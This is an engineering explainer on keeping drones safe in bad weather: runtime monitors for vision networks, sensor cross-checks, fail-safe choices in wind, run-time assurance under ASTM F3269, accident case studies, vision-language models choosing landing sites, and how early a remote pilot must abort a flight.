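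Image-quality checks cannot establish whether the network can detect a landing pad. It may find one in a dim image, or miss one in an image that passes every check.

### Detecting images unlike the training data

An unfamiliar-input detector checks whether an image resembles those the network was trained on. If it doesn't, engineers call the image "out of distribution". Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a simple detector for a network that finds runways in images taken from a landing aircraft. They measured the brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (how varied the pixel values are) of every training image. They then fitted a curve to the spread of each property and marked off the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. In flight, the monitor would reject an image if any of these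 properties fell in the extremes.

A drone can check whether a camera image differs from those used to train its vision network. This resembles an image-quality check, except that the limits come from the training data, so dusk images pass if the network trained on thousands of them. Unfamiliarity doesn't reliably indicate an error, because the network may handle a strange image correctly or fail on an ordinary one.

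### Predicting the network's own errors

Another kind of monitor checks the network's internal values for signs of a mistake. Dario and colleagues recorded the values in the network's last internal layer each time it found a training runway correctly. They sorted these records into groups and drew a "box" around each group, spanning the lowest to the highest recorded number for each value in the layer. A new detection is suspect if its values fall outside all the boxes.

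Engineers can also train a second model on examples of the network's errors. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a comparison on one network in which novelty detection was good at spotting new situations, but the trained error predictor was better at predicting errors. However, an error predictor needs examples of failure, and drone failures in heavy rain or fog are hard to collect safely.

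EASA's guidance on machine learning calls for monitoring a network's internal picture of the scene as well as its inputs and outputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) tried to make this internal check easier for a person to inspect. They broke the network's internal values down into 512 recurring patterns. Patterns that appeared equally often in images from four sources tended to correspond to runway edges, markings and the horizon, while others tracked the colours or textures of one source. The monitor accepts an image only if enough of a chosen set of 34 patterns are present.

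Given one image with a runway and one without, this monitor ranked them correctly 96% of the time. The images without a runway were crops from elsewhere in the same pictures, so the test shows that the monitor can detect a missing runway. The test did not include runways half hidden by fog, where the network might find the right patterns but still misplace the runway's corners by several pixels. At a distance of several kilometres, an error of more than two pixels can throw the estimated position off by hundreds of metres.

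### An error monitor on a real drone

Lanegger and colleagues tested a monitor that predicts errors in a drone's position estimates, using data from outdoor flights. It examines only the speed that the position estimator reports. When the camera and the motion sensors disagree, the estimate tends to jump about faster than a drone can move. The monitor measures how much of the variation in reported speed over the past second is rapid, for example above 10 cycles per second, and raises an alarm when there is too much.

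The drone recorded 23 minutes of data with a camera, a lidar and a radar, each feeding its own estimator. Changing light, fast motion, vibration and moving objects caused failures, which added up to about a minute and a half. With the best settings for each estimator, the results were:

| Estimator | Share of failures detected | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 58% | 84% |
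| Camera | 60% | 71% |
| Radar | 51% | 61% |

The monitor thus missed between two-fifths and half of the failed data. It did worst on slow, smooth drift, which looks like ordinary motion, and the camera-based estimator usually failed this way. When the researchers set the alarm from healthy data alone, allowing false alarms in 1.5% of cases, it detected 45% of the camera failures. Even that false-alarm rate is high for a flight, because the monitor checked ten short windows a second and would therefore flag a healthy one about every seven seconds. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but delay the warning. The drone also averaged only 0.14 m/s in the healthy data, so the settings may not suit a drone in cruise.

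### What monitoring costs: the 2026 landing study

Dario and colleagues compared their monitors on the same images. The network was a small version of the widely used object detector YOLOv5, trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. To imitate bad weather and faulty cameras, they made copies with extra brightness, fog, random noise, defocus or a blur like frosted glass, each at three strengths.

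They counted an answer as correct only if the box that the network drew matched the true one closely, with the overlap covering at least 70% of the two boxes' combined area. A missed runway or an extra false one made the whole image wrong. Three metrics then describe a monitor:

- Safety gain is the number of wrong answers that the monitor rejects, divided by the number of all images.
- Residual hazard is the number of wrong answers that it accepts, divided by the number of all images.
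- Availability cost is the number of correct answers that it rejects, divided by the number of all images.

Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost are all shares of all images, so the first two add up to the network's error rate without a monitor. For the mildest increase in brightness, that rate was 0.281. The unfamiliar-input detector cut the hazard to 0.043, with an availability cost of 0.572. The box monitor, which looks for the network's own errors, cut the hazard only to 0.215, with an availability cost of 0.085.

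On 1,000 such images, the network would get 281 wrong and 719 right. The unfamiliar-input detector would reject 238 of the wrong answers and 572 of the right ones, leaving 190 answers, of which 43 (23%) would still be wrong. The box monitor would leave 849 answers, of which 215 (25%) would be wrong. Neither monitor makes an accepted answer much more likely to be right, since 28% of answers would be wrong with no monitor at all.

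The low hazard of 0.043 comes mostly from rejecting nearly everything. A monitor that threw away 81% of the images at random would have reached about 0.053. The same calculation for other conditions gives a similar picture:

| Images | Error rate without a monitor | Monitor | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.202 | Unfamiliar-input | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% |
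| | | Box | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18% |
| Slightly brighter | 0.281 | Unfamiliar-input | 0.043 | 0.572 | 23% |
| | | Box | 0.215 | 0.085 | 25% |
| Thickest fog | 0.293 | Unfamiliar-input | 0.012 | 0.666 | 23% |
| | | Box | 0.213 | 0.090 | 26% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 0.386 | Unfamiliar-input | 0.327 | 0.134 | 41% |
| | | Box | 0.326 | 0.108 | 39% |

The frosted-glass result is the most worrying for a drone in rain, since a wet lens may produce a similar blur. The blur hardly changed the four properties that the unfamiliar-input detector measures. The detector rejected a smaller share of the wrong answers (16%) than of the right ones (22%), so the accepted answers were slightly less reliable than with no monitor. At the strongest increase in brightness, it rejected every image, which removed the hazard of wrong answers but left the aircraft with no vision.

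Dario and colleagues argue that a high rejection rate is tolerable in conditions that seldom occur. That may be true on average across a fleet, but a drone landing in fog is in those conditions for the whole approach. If the camera took ten images a second and the monitor accepted 19% of them, the drone would get about two usable images a second, provided the rejections were evenly spread. But successive images share the same light, so the monitor is more likely to reject all of them for a minute at a time. The drone then needs another way to navigate, or a place where it can land without using the camera.

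A third monitor used no images and checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the range the system was designed for. On the unaltered images, the three monitors together cut the hazard from 0.202 to 0.105 and reduced availability by 0.311. They caught about half of the errors but also discarded nearly two-fifths of the correct answers. According to the paper, the resulting availability is too low for safety-critical use.

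These figures describe single images from an aircraft approaching a runway, and a wrong box in one image is unlikely to cause a crash by itself. Software that combines many images can correct an occasional error, though not one that persists from frame to frame. Better detectors than these deliberately simple ones may exist. But a designer who reports only the residual hazard can make almost any monitor look good by setting it to reject more images.

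### Checking sensors against each other

A consistency check compares sources that ought to agree. If the camera-based estimate puts the drone's speed at 2 m/s and satellite navigation gives 6 m/s, at least one is wrong, even if both have high confidence scores. With three sources, the drone can reject a reading that disagrees with the other two.

Lanegger and colleagues used such a vote to label their flight data. If two of the three speed estimates agreed to within 0.2 m/s and the third differed from both, they marked the third as faulty. The method works only while at least two estimators are accurate. Where more than one had drifted, the researchers had to label the data by hand, and a drone has nobody on board to do that.

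Fog impairs both cameras and lidar, so two cameras and a lidar are not three independent checks. Radar, satellite navigation and a barometer are better checks because they fail for different reasons. Altitude readings need particular care because software that wrongly concludes the drone has landed may stop the motors. This happened to two Amazon test drones after their altitude sensors gave wrong readings in rain.

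Software can also compare changes in the camera image with the drone's own movements. If the drone moves a metre to the left, a nearby tree should shift to the right in the image by a predictable amount. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) develops this idea by predicting what the perception system should output when healthy and under each of several possible faults, including blur and loss of vision. The software can then choose control commands that make the faults easier to tell apart. In strong wind, a drone does not move exactly as commanded, so the prediction must also use its measured acceleration and rotation.

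### A satellite-navigation check for landing images

A drone can also check measurements within a single image against each other. Valentin, Katz and colleagues borrowed a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) from satellite navigation. A satellite receiver needs four satellites to work out its position and the error of its clock. With a fifth, it can test whether all five signals fit one position. If they do not, at least one is faulty.

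In the landing version, the four corners of the runway replace the satellites. The check has five steps:

1. A neural network marks the four corners in the image and predicts its likely error for each.
2. Software finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the four marks, using the runway's known dimensions.
3. It calculates where the corners should appear from that position.
4. It divides each remaining gap by its predicted error, squares the results and adds them up, after a correction for the fitting in step 2.
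5. If the total is too large, it rejects the whole set of marks.

Four corners give eight numbers, two per corner. Solving for position and attitude uses six, which leaves two for the check. If the errors follow a bell curve of the predicted size, the sum of their squares, with each error first divided by its predicted size, exceeds 9.2 in 1% of healthy images. At 30 images a second, that would mean a false alarm about every three seconds. A threshold of 27.6 would reduce false alarms to one in a million images, or about one every nine hours, but it would also miss larger faults.

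The images came from the same runway collection that Dario and colleagues used, with 10,093 for training and 1,261 for validation. The best version of the network placed the corners with an average error of 0.5 pixels. The version used to test the monitor had an average error of 0.8 pixels, and its predicted errors were about 20% too small. With a threshold of 9.2, that underestimate would raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 4%.

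To test the monitor, the researchers took a mistake the network had really made, placing the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, and introduced the same shift into all the validation images. No aircraft position was consistent with both the correct near corners and the misplaced far ones, and the totals for the faulty images were clearly separate from those for the healthy ones.

A shift of 184 metres is a large fault, and the researchers introduced it artificially. The study does not show how small a fault the check can detect, or how it performs in rain, fog or glare. The check can also miss errors that affect all the corners alike. If a film of water on the lens moves every corner ten pixels to the left, the picture looks almost the same as one from a camera pointing slightly further to the right, so the total stays low and the check passes.

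The method could suit a drone landing on a pad with known markings, and extra markings would provide more redundant measurements. It would still miss errors caused by water on the lens, because the water would shift the extra markings too. To detect that kind of error, the drone has to compare the camera's result with a source that doesn't depend on the lens, such as satellite navigation or a gyroscope.

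## Which fail-safe action works when the weather worsens?

Once a monitor has correctly detected trouble, the drone can slow down or hold, change height, return to base, divert to another site, or land where it is. The weather that caused the alarm may already have removed something the chosen action depends on, so the drone needs a response it can still carry out.

| Action | What must still work | Weather that can remove it |
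|---|---|---|
| Slow down or hold | Position estimate, spare thrust, energy for the wait | Wind close to top airspeed, or bad weather that outlasts the battery |
| Change height | Height estimate, spare thrust for a climb, a map or a view of obstacles | Ice or gusts during a climb, fog during a descent |
| Return to base | Position estimate, a stored home position, airspeed above the headwind, energy for the whole trip | Headwind, and cold or ice that drains the battery |
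| Divert | Position estimate, a prepared site within reach, energy for that trip | Wind blowing from the direction of the site, fog over it |
| Land at once | Height estimate, thrust to control the descent, a way to find clear ground | Fog, rain or glare that spoils vision, wind that carries the drone sideways |

A drone cannot carry out any of these actions if its motors lose power. In April 2020, a Yuneec H520 flying in turbulent wind at Hove, on the English south coast, fell 15 metres with its battery 97.7% charged. According to the AAIB (2020), the manufacturer concluded that the battery had probably worked loose.

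### Holding, slowing and changing height

Holding position is often the first response. For most fail-safes, PX4 makes the drone hold for a set number of seconds before it does anything else, so that the remote pilot can notice and override the next step. This works well for a passing gust. In an 18 m/s wind, though, a drone with a top airspeed of 16 m/s drifts downwind at 2 m/s while trying to hold position, and it uses battery that it may need later.

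Holding position can go badly in strong wind, as it did at a drone show in Melbourne in July 2023. Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB (2025), found that a swarm of 500 drones met wind above its published limit shortly after launch and more than twice that limit near the show area. While some drones were holding, the ground computer lost contact with almost 400 drones. In all, 427 ended up in the harbour.

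Slowing down does more for vision than for control. The distance a drone needs to stop is roughly

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

With a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 4 m/s², a drone needs 36 metres to stop from 15 m/s but only 10 metres from 7 m/s. If fog hides obstacles until they are 20 metres away, only the slower drone can stop in time. But the slower trip takes about twice as long, and a multirotor uses nearly as much power at low speed as in moderate cruise. A winged drone cannot slow below the airspeed that keeps it flying.

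Descending can restore some control, because wind is usually weaker near the ground. A common approximation for open country is that wind speed is proportional to the seventh root of height. A 15 m/s wind at 120 metres would then be about 12.3 m/s at 30 metres, and a drone with an airspeed of 16 m/s could fly into it at about 3.7 m/s over the ground instead of 1 m/s. The approximation fails among buildings, and descending brings the drone closer to trees, cables and cranes.

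At Hinkley Point in Somerset in July 2017, a change in the wind made a winged survey drone fly wider turns than normal and overshoot its waypoints. During one overshoot it began a programmed descent over a construction site and hit a crane, according to the AAIB. The descent would have been safe where the operator had planned it. A drone that flies home at a fixed altitude, as DeltaQuad's does, may clear every obstacle but stay in the stronger wind.

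### How far a drone can return against the wind

A drone flying home into a headwind advances only at the speed left over after it has cancelled the wind. It can keep going until the battery reaches the reserve set aside for landing:

return range = (airspeed − headwind) × (endurance − reserve)

Suppose a drone flies at 16 m/s and has ten minutes of battery left, including a two-minute reserve. That leaves 480 seconds for the trip.

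| Headwind | Speed over the ground | Return range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 m/s | 7,680 m |
| 8 m/s | 8 m/s | 3,840 m |
| 12 m/s | 4 m/s | 1,920 m |
| 15 m/s | 1 m/s | 480 m |
| 16 m/s | 0 | 0 |

Every extra metre per second of wind shortens the range by 480 metres. A wind estimate that is 2 m/s too low, an error some of the estimators described earlier make, therefore overstates the range by 960 metres. The real range may be shorter still, because the formula assumes that the battery drains at the same rate in any wind. Wingtra, which makes a winged survey drone, warns in *Early RTH due to low battery* that the drone uses more energy in wind.

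The problem can go unnoticed on the outward flight. With a 12 m/s tailwind, the example drone covers the ground at 28 m/s and is 1,920 metres from home after 69 seconds. Flying back against the same wind takes 480 seconds.

A fixed rule to return home in strong wind can therefore fail in the wind that triggers it. By default, DeltaQuad drones return home when the wind exceeds 14 m/s, and users can choose an immediate landing instead only in an advanced mode. In a 14 m/s wind, a drone with the example's airspeed and battery could get home from 960 metres, but from 2,000 metres it would run out of battery on the way, possibly over people.

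Waiting to confirm that the wind is strong makes the return harder. According to Wingtra's *Failsafe scenarios*, its drone issues a warning after ten seconds in wind above 8 m/s and returns after 30 seconds in wind above 12 m/s. The delay keeps brief gusts from ending flights. But if the example drone were flying downwind, it would travel another 840 metres in those 30 seconds and need three and a half minutes to fly that distance back. Wingtra's separate low-battery return partly compensates, since it starts earlier when the drone is further from home.

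A better rule is to estimate the trip home before the drone starts it. An example script for winged drones, ArduPilot's *plane-wind-fs.lua*, splits the wind into the part along the route home and the part across it. It then estimates the time needed to turn and fly home, and compares this with the battery's remaining time less a 30-second margin. If the drone would make no headway, the script reports that it "can not get home" but still commands a return, because it contains no other action.

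A return also needs a stored home position. Near Henley-on-Thames in April 2021, a police drone had no satellite signal before take-off, so it did not record where it started. Pressing the return button did not bring it back. The AAIB reported that the drone drifted in the wind and landed automatically about 5 kilometres away, undamaged.

### Diverting or landing where it is

A headwind that prevents the drone from returning home also lets it fly further downwind. In a 12 m/s wind, the example drone could reach a site 1,920 metres upwind or 13,440 metres downwind. If turning time is ignored, the places it can reach lie within a circle whose radius is airspeed multiplied by usable time, or 7,680 metres. The wind moves the circle's centre 5,760 metres downwind of the drone.

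At a wind speed of 16 m/s, the edge of the circle passes through the drone's position, so the drone can reach nothing upwind. At 20 m/s, it can reach only sites within about 53° of the downwind direction. An operator that prepares alternates on only one side of a route may therefore have none that the drone can reach on a windy day. To land on a small pad, a multirotor also has to hold its position above it, so the wind near the ground has to be below the drone's top airspeed, even if the wind higher up is not.

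Landing at once needs the least energy, but the drone has to land on whatever ground is below. A descent from 60 metres at 2 m/s takes 30 seconds. If the wind exceeds the drone's top airspeed by 2 m/s, the drone drifts 60 metres in that time. A multirotor that has lost its position estimate may drift much further, because it can stay level but cannot correct for the wind. In a steady 12 m/s wind, it could travel up to 360 metres during the same descent. Wingtra warns that its drone may drift in this way if it loses satellite navigation and lands from wherever it is.

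Landing can also be dangerous if there are obstacles where the drone comes down. In September 2022, a Wing delivery drone in Browns Plains, Australia, came to rest on an 11,000-volt power line after what the company called a precautionary controlled landing. The drone caught fire, and about 2,000 homes lost power for 45 minutes (Wessling, 2022, *Wing delivery drone crashes into power lines in Australia*). Wessling does not say what prompted the landing. The AAIB found that the police drone that blew away at Poole in 2020 began an automatic landing when its battery ran low and hit the wall of a house.

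The best action depends on how long the weather will last and where the drone is relative to its landing sites. Holding makes sense in a short gust if the drone has thrust to spare. Returning makes sense when home lies downwind or the calculated trip leaves a comfortable battery reserve. When the headwind rules that out, diverting to a prepared site downwind or across the wind is safer than a long flight back to base. In thickening fog or rain, an early landing may be best even with plenty of battery left, because the sensors that find clear ground become less reliable as the weather worsens.

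### Switching while the backup can still recover

Run-time assurance handles this choice with separate components. An untrusted controller normally flies the drone. It may be a neural network or another program too complex for engineers to verify fully. When a simpler monitor detects trouble, a switch transfers control to a backup that engineers have verified. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems (2021)* notes that the untrusted controller could also be a human pilot.

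Engineers named this arrangement the simplex architecture in the late 1990s. Crewed aviation has a version of it in the Boeing 777, which, according to *Certified Control* (2021), runs a complex controller alongside a secondary one based on the simpler control laws of the 747, which keeps the aircraft within limits the older design could handle.

Deciding when to switch to the backup is the hard part. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the backup can keep the system within its safety limits from that point on. Suppose the example drone is 1,500 metres from home in a 14 m/s headwind, with 480 seconds of usable battery. The return would take 750 seconds, so if returning is the only backup, the state is already unrecoverable, even if the drone is flying steadily and exactly on course.

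A monitor can track the time to spare directly:

spare time = usable endurance − distance home / (airspeed − headwind)

At 1,500 metres in a 12 m/s headwind, the drone has 480 − 375 = 105 seconds to spare. That margin falls to zero at 12.9 m/s, so a fixed limit of 14 m/s would trigger the switch too late. At 500 metres, the drone would still have 230 seconds to spare in a 14 m/s headwind. A fixed wind limit can protect the drone's structure or control, but it does not indicate when the drone can no longer return.

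The switch also has to allow for delay. A common method is to multiply the fastest rate at which the state can change by the time between checks, and shrink the recoverable region by that amount. When the example drone flies away from home with a 12 m/s tailwind, each second uses one second of battery and adds seven seconds to the return trip, so its spare time falls by eight seconds every second. A monitor that waits 30 seconds to confirm the wind would use up 240 seconds of spare time, equal to half the usable battery in the example. It has to start waiting early enough that the drone can still return afterwards.

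Once the backup has taken over, the monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. With a single threshold of 12 m/s, a wind that fluctuates between 11 and 13 m/s could make the drone repeatedly turn for home and resume its delivery. Engineers call this chattering. Hysteresis prevents it by making the condition for switching back stricter than the condition for switching over. For example, the drone might start its return above 12 m/s and resume the delivery only after two minutes below 9 m/s.

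Sometimes a drone should finish an emergency landing even if it regains an accurate position. Wingtra's drone instead interrupts the landing and flies home. That is sensible high above the ground after a short satellite outage, but if the signal comes and goes near rooftops, the drone could descend and climb repeatedly. Requiring a minimum period of good position data before the drone interrupts a landing, or setting a height below which it always completes the landing, would reduce this risk.

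### What ASTM F3269 asks for

The main industry standard for this design is ASTM International's F3269-21, which ASTM lists as active. Its title begins *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard separates two limits that the spare-time example also needs. "Predefined bounds" mark the edge of safety, such as the drone reaching its battery reserve before it reaches home. The monitor's trigger threshold lies inside these bounds so that the backup has time to act. If the system crosses the predefined bounds, it has failed, even if the backup was working at the time.

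The standard requires the designer to account for every delay from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The monitor must be able to switch from the main controller to a backup, from one backup to another, and back to the main controller. If several backups are available, it needs a way to choose between them, such as picking the one with the lowest risk. PX4 uses a simpler rule and takes the more severe action when two fail-safes trigger different ones. Landing therefore overrides returning, even over a motorway, where landing could be more dangerous.

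F3269 recommends preventing chattering and setting an acceptable false-alarm rate, but requires neither. It gives no figure for either and leaves the wind limits to the designer.

It does require the designer to work out the system's coverage:

coverage = (conditions that a monitor can judge) ∩ (conditions that a backup can handle)

The symbol ∩ means that both must be true. The designer must also ensure that the drone uses the system only within this coverage. For example, a drone might return by satellite navigation in fog and land using its camera in a strong headwind. If fog and a strong headwind arrive together, neither backup works, even if the designer tested both successfully, because the wind prevents the return and the fog blocks the camera's view. The designer must then add another backup or exclude that combination from the operating limits.

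Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who contributed to the F3269 standard, wrote *ASTM F3269* while the standard was being revised. According to the paper, the monitor, switch and backup need the same level of assurance as the function they protect would need by itself. The standard also requires the backup to use only data that has passed validity and consistency checks. This condition is demanding for an emergency landing that relies on a neural network, since such a network is usually the part that needs a backup.

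Run-time assurance was designed mainly to contain faulty or unpredictable software. A drone already at its top airspeed gains nothing from a simpler controller commanding the same motors to fly the same route. The backup has to be less demanding for the drone than the original task, and the monitor has to start it before the wind makes it impossible too.

### Brixton: a backup that thought it was home

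In the early hours of January 18, 2018, a crew launched an Aeryon Skyranger R60, a four-rotor drone, in Brixton, south London. At a height of about 50 metres, it left the shelter of the surrounding buildings and began to drift, according to the AAIB's accident report, *Aeryon Skyranger R60, SR9112798* (2019). The ground control unit displayed a strong-wind message, which appears in winds above 45 km/h (12.5 m/s), and gave the pilot two options, "Home and Land" and "Ignore".

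The pilot chose neither option. The drone drifted out of sight over a five-storey building and, without a response, switched automatically to its return mode. A software error then made it treat its current position as home, so it started to land there. The pilot could not take over, probably because the building blocked the radio link. The drone hit a treetop about 15 metres up, fell and broke apart. Its camera was lost to view before the impact, and nobody was hurt.

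The manufacturer had known about the error since December 23, 2016. It finished a fix on June 6, 2017, but released it only on January 8, 2018, ten days before the accident. It knew of only one other case in operation and believed the conditions for the error were rare enough to make the delay acceptable. The operator did not know about the error or the update.

The error appeared only when the drone had issued a prompt of this type and could not hold its position. Strong wind can cause both. The fault was therefore rare across all flights but likely in the conditions the automatic return was meant for. Testing the return function in light wind would not have revealed it.

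Correct software might still not have saved the drone. Its operating manual allowed sustained wind of up to 65 km/h (18 m/s), and the drone recorded more than that for about 20 seconds. The AAIB considered a return in such wind difficult. But the wreckage lay only about 30 metres from the take-off point, so a correct return might have succeeded once the strongest wind had passed.

The crew had relied on a weather app without realising it gave forecast wind instead of current measurements. Observations from London City and Heathrow airports would have shown that conditions were marginal. Because the drone was light enough not to need certification, no authority oversaw how the manufacturer handled the software fault. After the accident, the operator added software updates to its maintenance checks and lowered its own wind limits.

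### Amazon's test in clear weather

Amazon calls its emergency landing a "safe contingent landing". According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the MK30 delivery drone can start one when it meets unexpected weather, an obstacle or other air traffic, or in rare cases when several systems fail. The drone switches from forward to vertical flight and uses onboard sensors to look for a clear place to land. Amazon tests the system in conditions that include fog and obstructed landing areas.

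On February 21, 2025, the company tested it at Pendleton, Oregon. Staff had placed a cart in the delivery area. As the MK30 hovered there, an employee flew another drone above it. The MK30 detected this drone and descended, but it struck the cart and came to rest on the ground nearby. It then made an unplanned takeoff, began to oscillate and crashed. The *Aviation Investigation Final Report* by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, gives the probable cause as the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle, which led to the loss of control.

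The weather played no evident part. The sky was clear, visibility was 10 miles and the wind was 6 knots (3 m/s). The drone detected the threat above it but did not avoid the one below, although conditions should have been close to ideal for its sensors. The report does not explain why the drone took off again after reaching the ground. For an emergency landing, this second take-off is at least as serious as the collision, because a drone has to recognise contact with the ground and keep its motors stopped to land successfully.

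The system had a better outcome in Waco, Texas, on November 18, 2025, when an MK30 clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a delivery. FLYING reports that the drone made a safe contingent landing with some propeller damage and no injuries. One successful landing after a cable strike is little evidence of how well the system would land a drone in fog or high wind.

Two earlier MK30 crashes at Pendleton, in December 2024, followed wrong altitude readings. According to FLYING, the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day, which contradicts the common account, reported by Bloomberg, that rain interfered with the sensors.

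### Choosing a landing site with a vision-language model

A drone over a city has to judge what a surface is as well as whether it is flat. Calm water and an empty road are both flat. Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Drones that Think on their Feet*, gave part of this judgement to vision-language models, which can interpret images and answer questions about them in words. They tested the method in a simulated city:

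1. A neural network estimates distances from the image of a downward-facing camera, and software picks out flat areas.
2. The vision-language model receives up to five cropped images of these areas and ranks them.
3. The software uses lidar to work out where the best area is, and the drone flies above it.
4. The model examines a closer image and either approves or rejects the landing.
5. If the model approves, the drone descends. Otherwise the process starts again.

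In the main test, the drone used OpenAI's GPT-5 and started from 20 points spread across the city. It landed safely 15 times (75%), always on an open roof. With only 20 trials, the true success rate in that simulation could plausibly be between about 51% and 91%. Of the other five runs, two ended on roofs crowded with equipment, two on highways, and one in a forced landing after the drone used up its ten attempts. On the last of those attempts, the model mistook pipes for birds and rejected a clear roof to protect them.

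The second look in step 4 was useful. In one run, it twice stopped a descent towards a highway after vehicles appeared. But the model kept choosing the same highway, and the drone landed there on the fifth attempt. A rule against landing on roads that might soon carry traffic would have been safer than repeated checks for vehicles.

The models were also slow. Average reply times ranged from 3.8 seconds for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 25.8 seconds for GPT-5. Safe landings typically took about 2.2 rounds, with two replies in each full round. For GPT-5, that means nearly two minutes of waiting, about a quarter of the usable battery in the return example. Ten full rounds with GPT-5 would take more than eight minutes, longer than that battery would last. The drone also has to hold its position while it waits, which may be impossible in strong wind.

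GPT-5 and Gemini ran in the cloud, so a lost link would have made them unavailable. The researchers ran a smaller model, InternVL 2.5, on a local computer, and it replied in 8.6 seconds. It ranked the roofs correctly in the basic trials, but when the images included 40% more of the surroundings, it chose the wrong roof every time in one of the two scenes. The team couldn't test it in complete landings because of hardware limits. Newer models will probably choose better and reply faster, but a drone that needs one in an emergency will still have to carry it or keep a working link to it.

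### Would it work with impaired vision?

Ortiz and colleagues also added simulated fog and rain to two simpler scenes, each with one clear roof and one cluttered roof. They ran 20 trials per scene and weather condition:

| Model | Safe landings in fog | Safe landings in rain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95–100% | 95–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90–100% | 95–100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30–90% | 35–50% |

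The results for the two stronger models are encouraging, but these scenes were much easier than the full city, where GPT-5 reached 75% without added bad weather. The study also assumes that the camera, lidar and motors remain trustworthy during the landing. In real rain, drops on the lens could spoil the search for flat areas, the ranking and the final check at the same time, because all three use the same camera. False lidar echoes from fog could send the drone to the wrong place even if the model chose a good landing site.

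The model's instructions add to the risk because they require it always to select a surface, and to reject the final approach only on clear evidence of danger. If fog hides a pipe or a person, the image contains no such evidence, and the model may approve the landing. When vision is impaired, the model should approve a landing only if the image clearly shows a safe surface. It would then reject more sites, so the drone would also need a limit on how long it searches.

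Combining many images can help with brief errors. *Evidence-Based Landing Site Selection and Vison-Based Landing for UAVs in Unstructured Environments* (2026) describes a method that accumulates evidence of flatness, slope and obstacles over successive frames and rejects any area too small for the drone. If a site starts with even odds of being safe and each of five independent frames doubles those odds, the odds reach 32 to 1. But if a water drop on the lens hides the same obstacle in all five frames, the method could reach the same odds for an unsafe site. So far, the method has worked in laboratory experiments and simulations.

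Information from outside the drone can reduce this dependence. *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that combines overhead images with map data to find flat areas, then checks them for less obvious hazards, such as places where crowds gather. An operator could use a similar method to list landing sites before take-off. A drone with a blinded camera could then divert to one of them by satellite navigation, if it had enough energy and could make headway against the wind.

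The list could not show whether someone had parked a van on the site that morning, so the drone would still need a sensor for the last few metres. The sensor would have to work in the prevailing weather, as radar might, or the ultrasound that Velmurugan and colleagues tested in fog. At a descent speed of 0.5 m/s, even ultrasound's range of 1.7 metres would leave the drone more than three seconds to stop.

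## How early must a remote pilot abort a flight?

A return, diversion or landing has to begin while the drone can still complete it. When a remote pilot gives the order, several delays come first. The drone or a ground system has to detect the trouble and raise an alert. The pilot has to notice the alert and decide what to do. The command then has to cross the link, and the drone has to brake or turn. The abort is early enough only if

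detection + alert + noticing + deciding + link delay + manoeuvre < time remaining

How early a pilot must abort depends on how the pilot plans to end the flight. A drone may lose the ability to fly home several minutes before it loses the ability to land in a nearby field, and the pilot cannot abort remotely once the link fails. Each option therefore has its own deadline, and when a pilot misses one, the remaining options are usually harder to carry out.

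### How long the link takes

A working link adds very little delay. In *ReDrone5G*, Mehmood, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured the time between sending a command to a drone and receiving its response over a commercial 5G network in Sivas, Türkiye. The average was 98 milliseconds, and about 95% of the measurements were below 150. A private network in Trondheim, Norway, averaged 68 milliseconds. The Sivas flights stayed within 100 metres of the pilot and no more than about 25 metres up, much lower than a delivery drone cruises.

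Height makes a mobile connection less steady. A phone on the ground usually receives one or two masts well, but a drone above the rooftops receives many at similar strength and keeps switching between them. According to *A Vertical Look at UAV Connectivity in the Wild* (2026), a drone on a 4G network switched three to four times as often at high altitude, up to 7.1 times a minute, even though the signal there was stronger. Just over half of the switches shortened the delay, but the worst one added 275 milliseconds. Satellite links also have delay spikes. *Experimental Evaluation of a UAV-Mounted LEO Satellite Backhaul for Emergency Connectivity* (2026) reports that round trips on a Starlink connection generally took less than 50 milliseconds but rose to as much as 140 about every 13 seconds.

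Rare long delays matter more than the average delay. *Improving Drones Command and Control Link Reliability* reports older 4G measurements at heights up to 100 metres, in which between 97.6% and 99.6% of the packets sent to the drone arrived within 50 milliseconds. The slowest one in a thousand took about a second, because a weakening radio connection can drop several packets in a row. Even that delay is short compared with the time a pilot needs to respond.

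### How long the pilot takes

In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, NASA researchers Monk, Rorie and colleagues measured how quickly military drone pilots responded to conflicts with other traffic under favourable conditions. The pilots controlled one, three or five simulated aircraft and faced six conflicts in each 40-minute session. An alert sounded for each conflict, and the display marked the headings and altitudes to avoid. Pilots sent the first avoiding manoeuvre after an average of 12 seconds with one aircraft and 15 seconds with three or five.

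Pilots take much longer when nothing draws their attention to the problem. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues (2024) asked ten licensed drone pilots to each supervise four simulated drones over a wildfire. In one scenario, a change in the weather reduced visibility for all four drones. Only five pilots responded, taking 67 seconds on average. This average excludes the five who never responded, so it understates the delay an operator should plan for.

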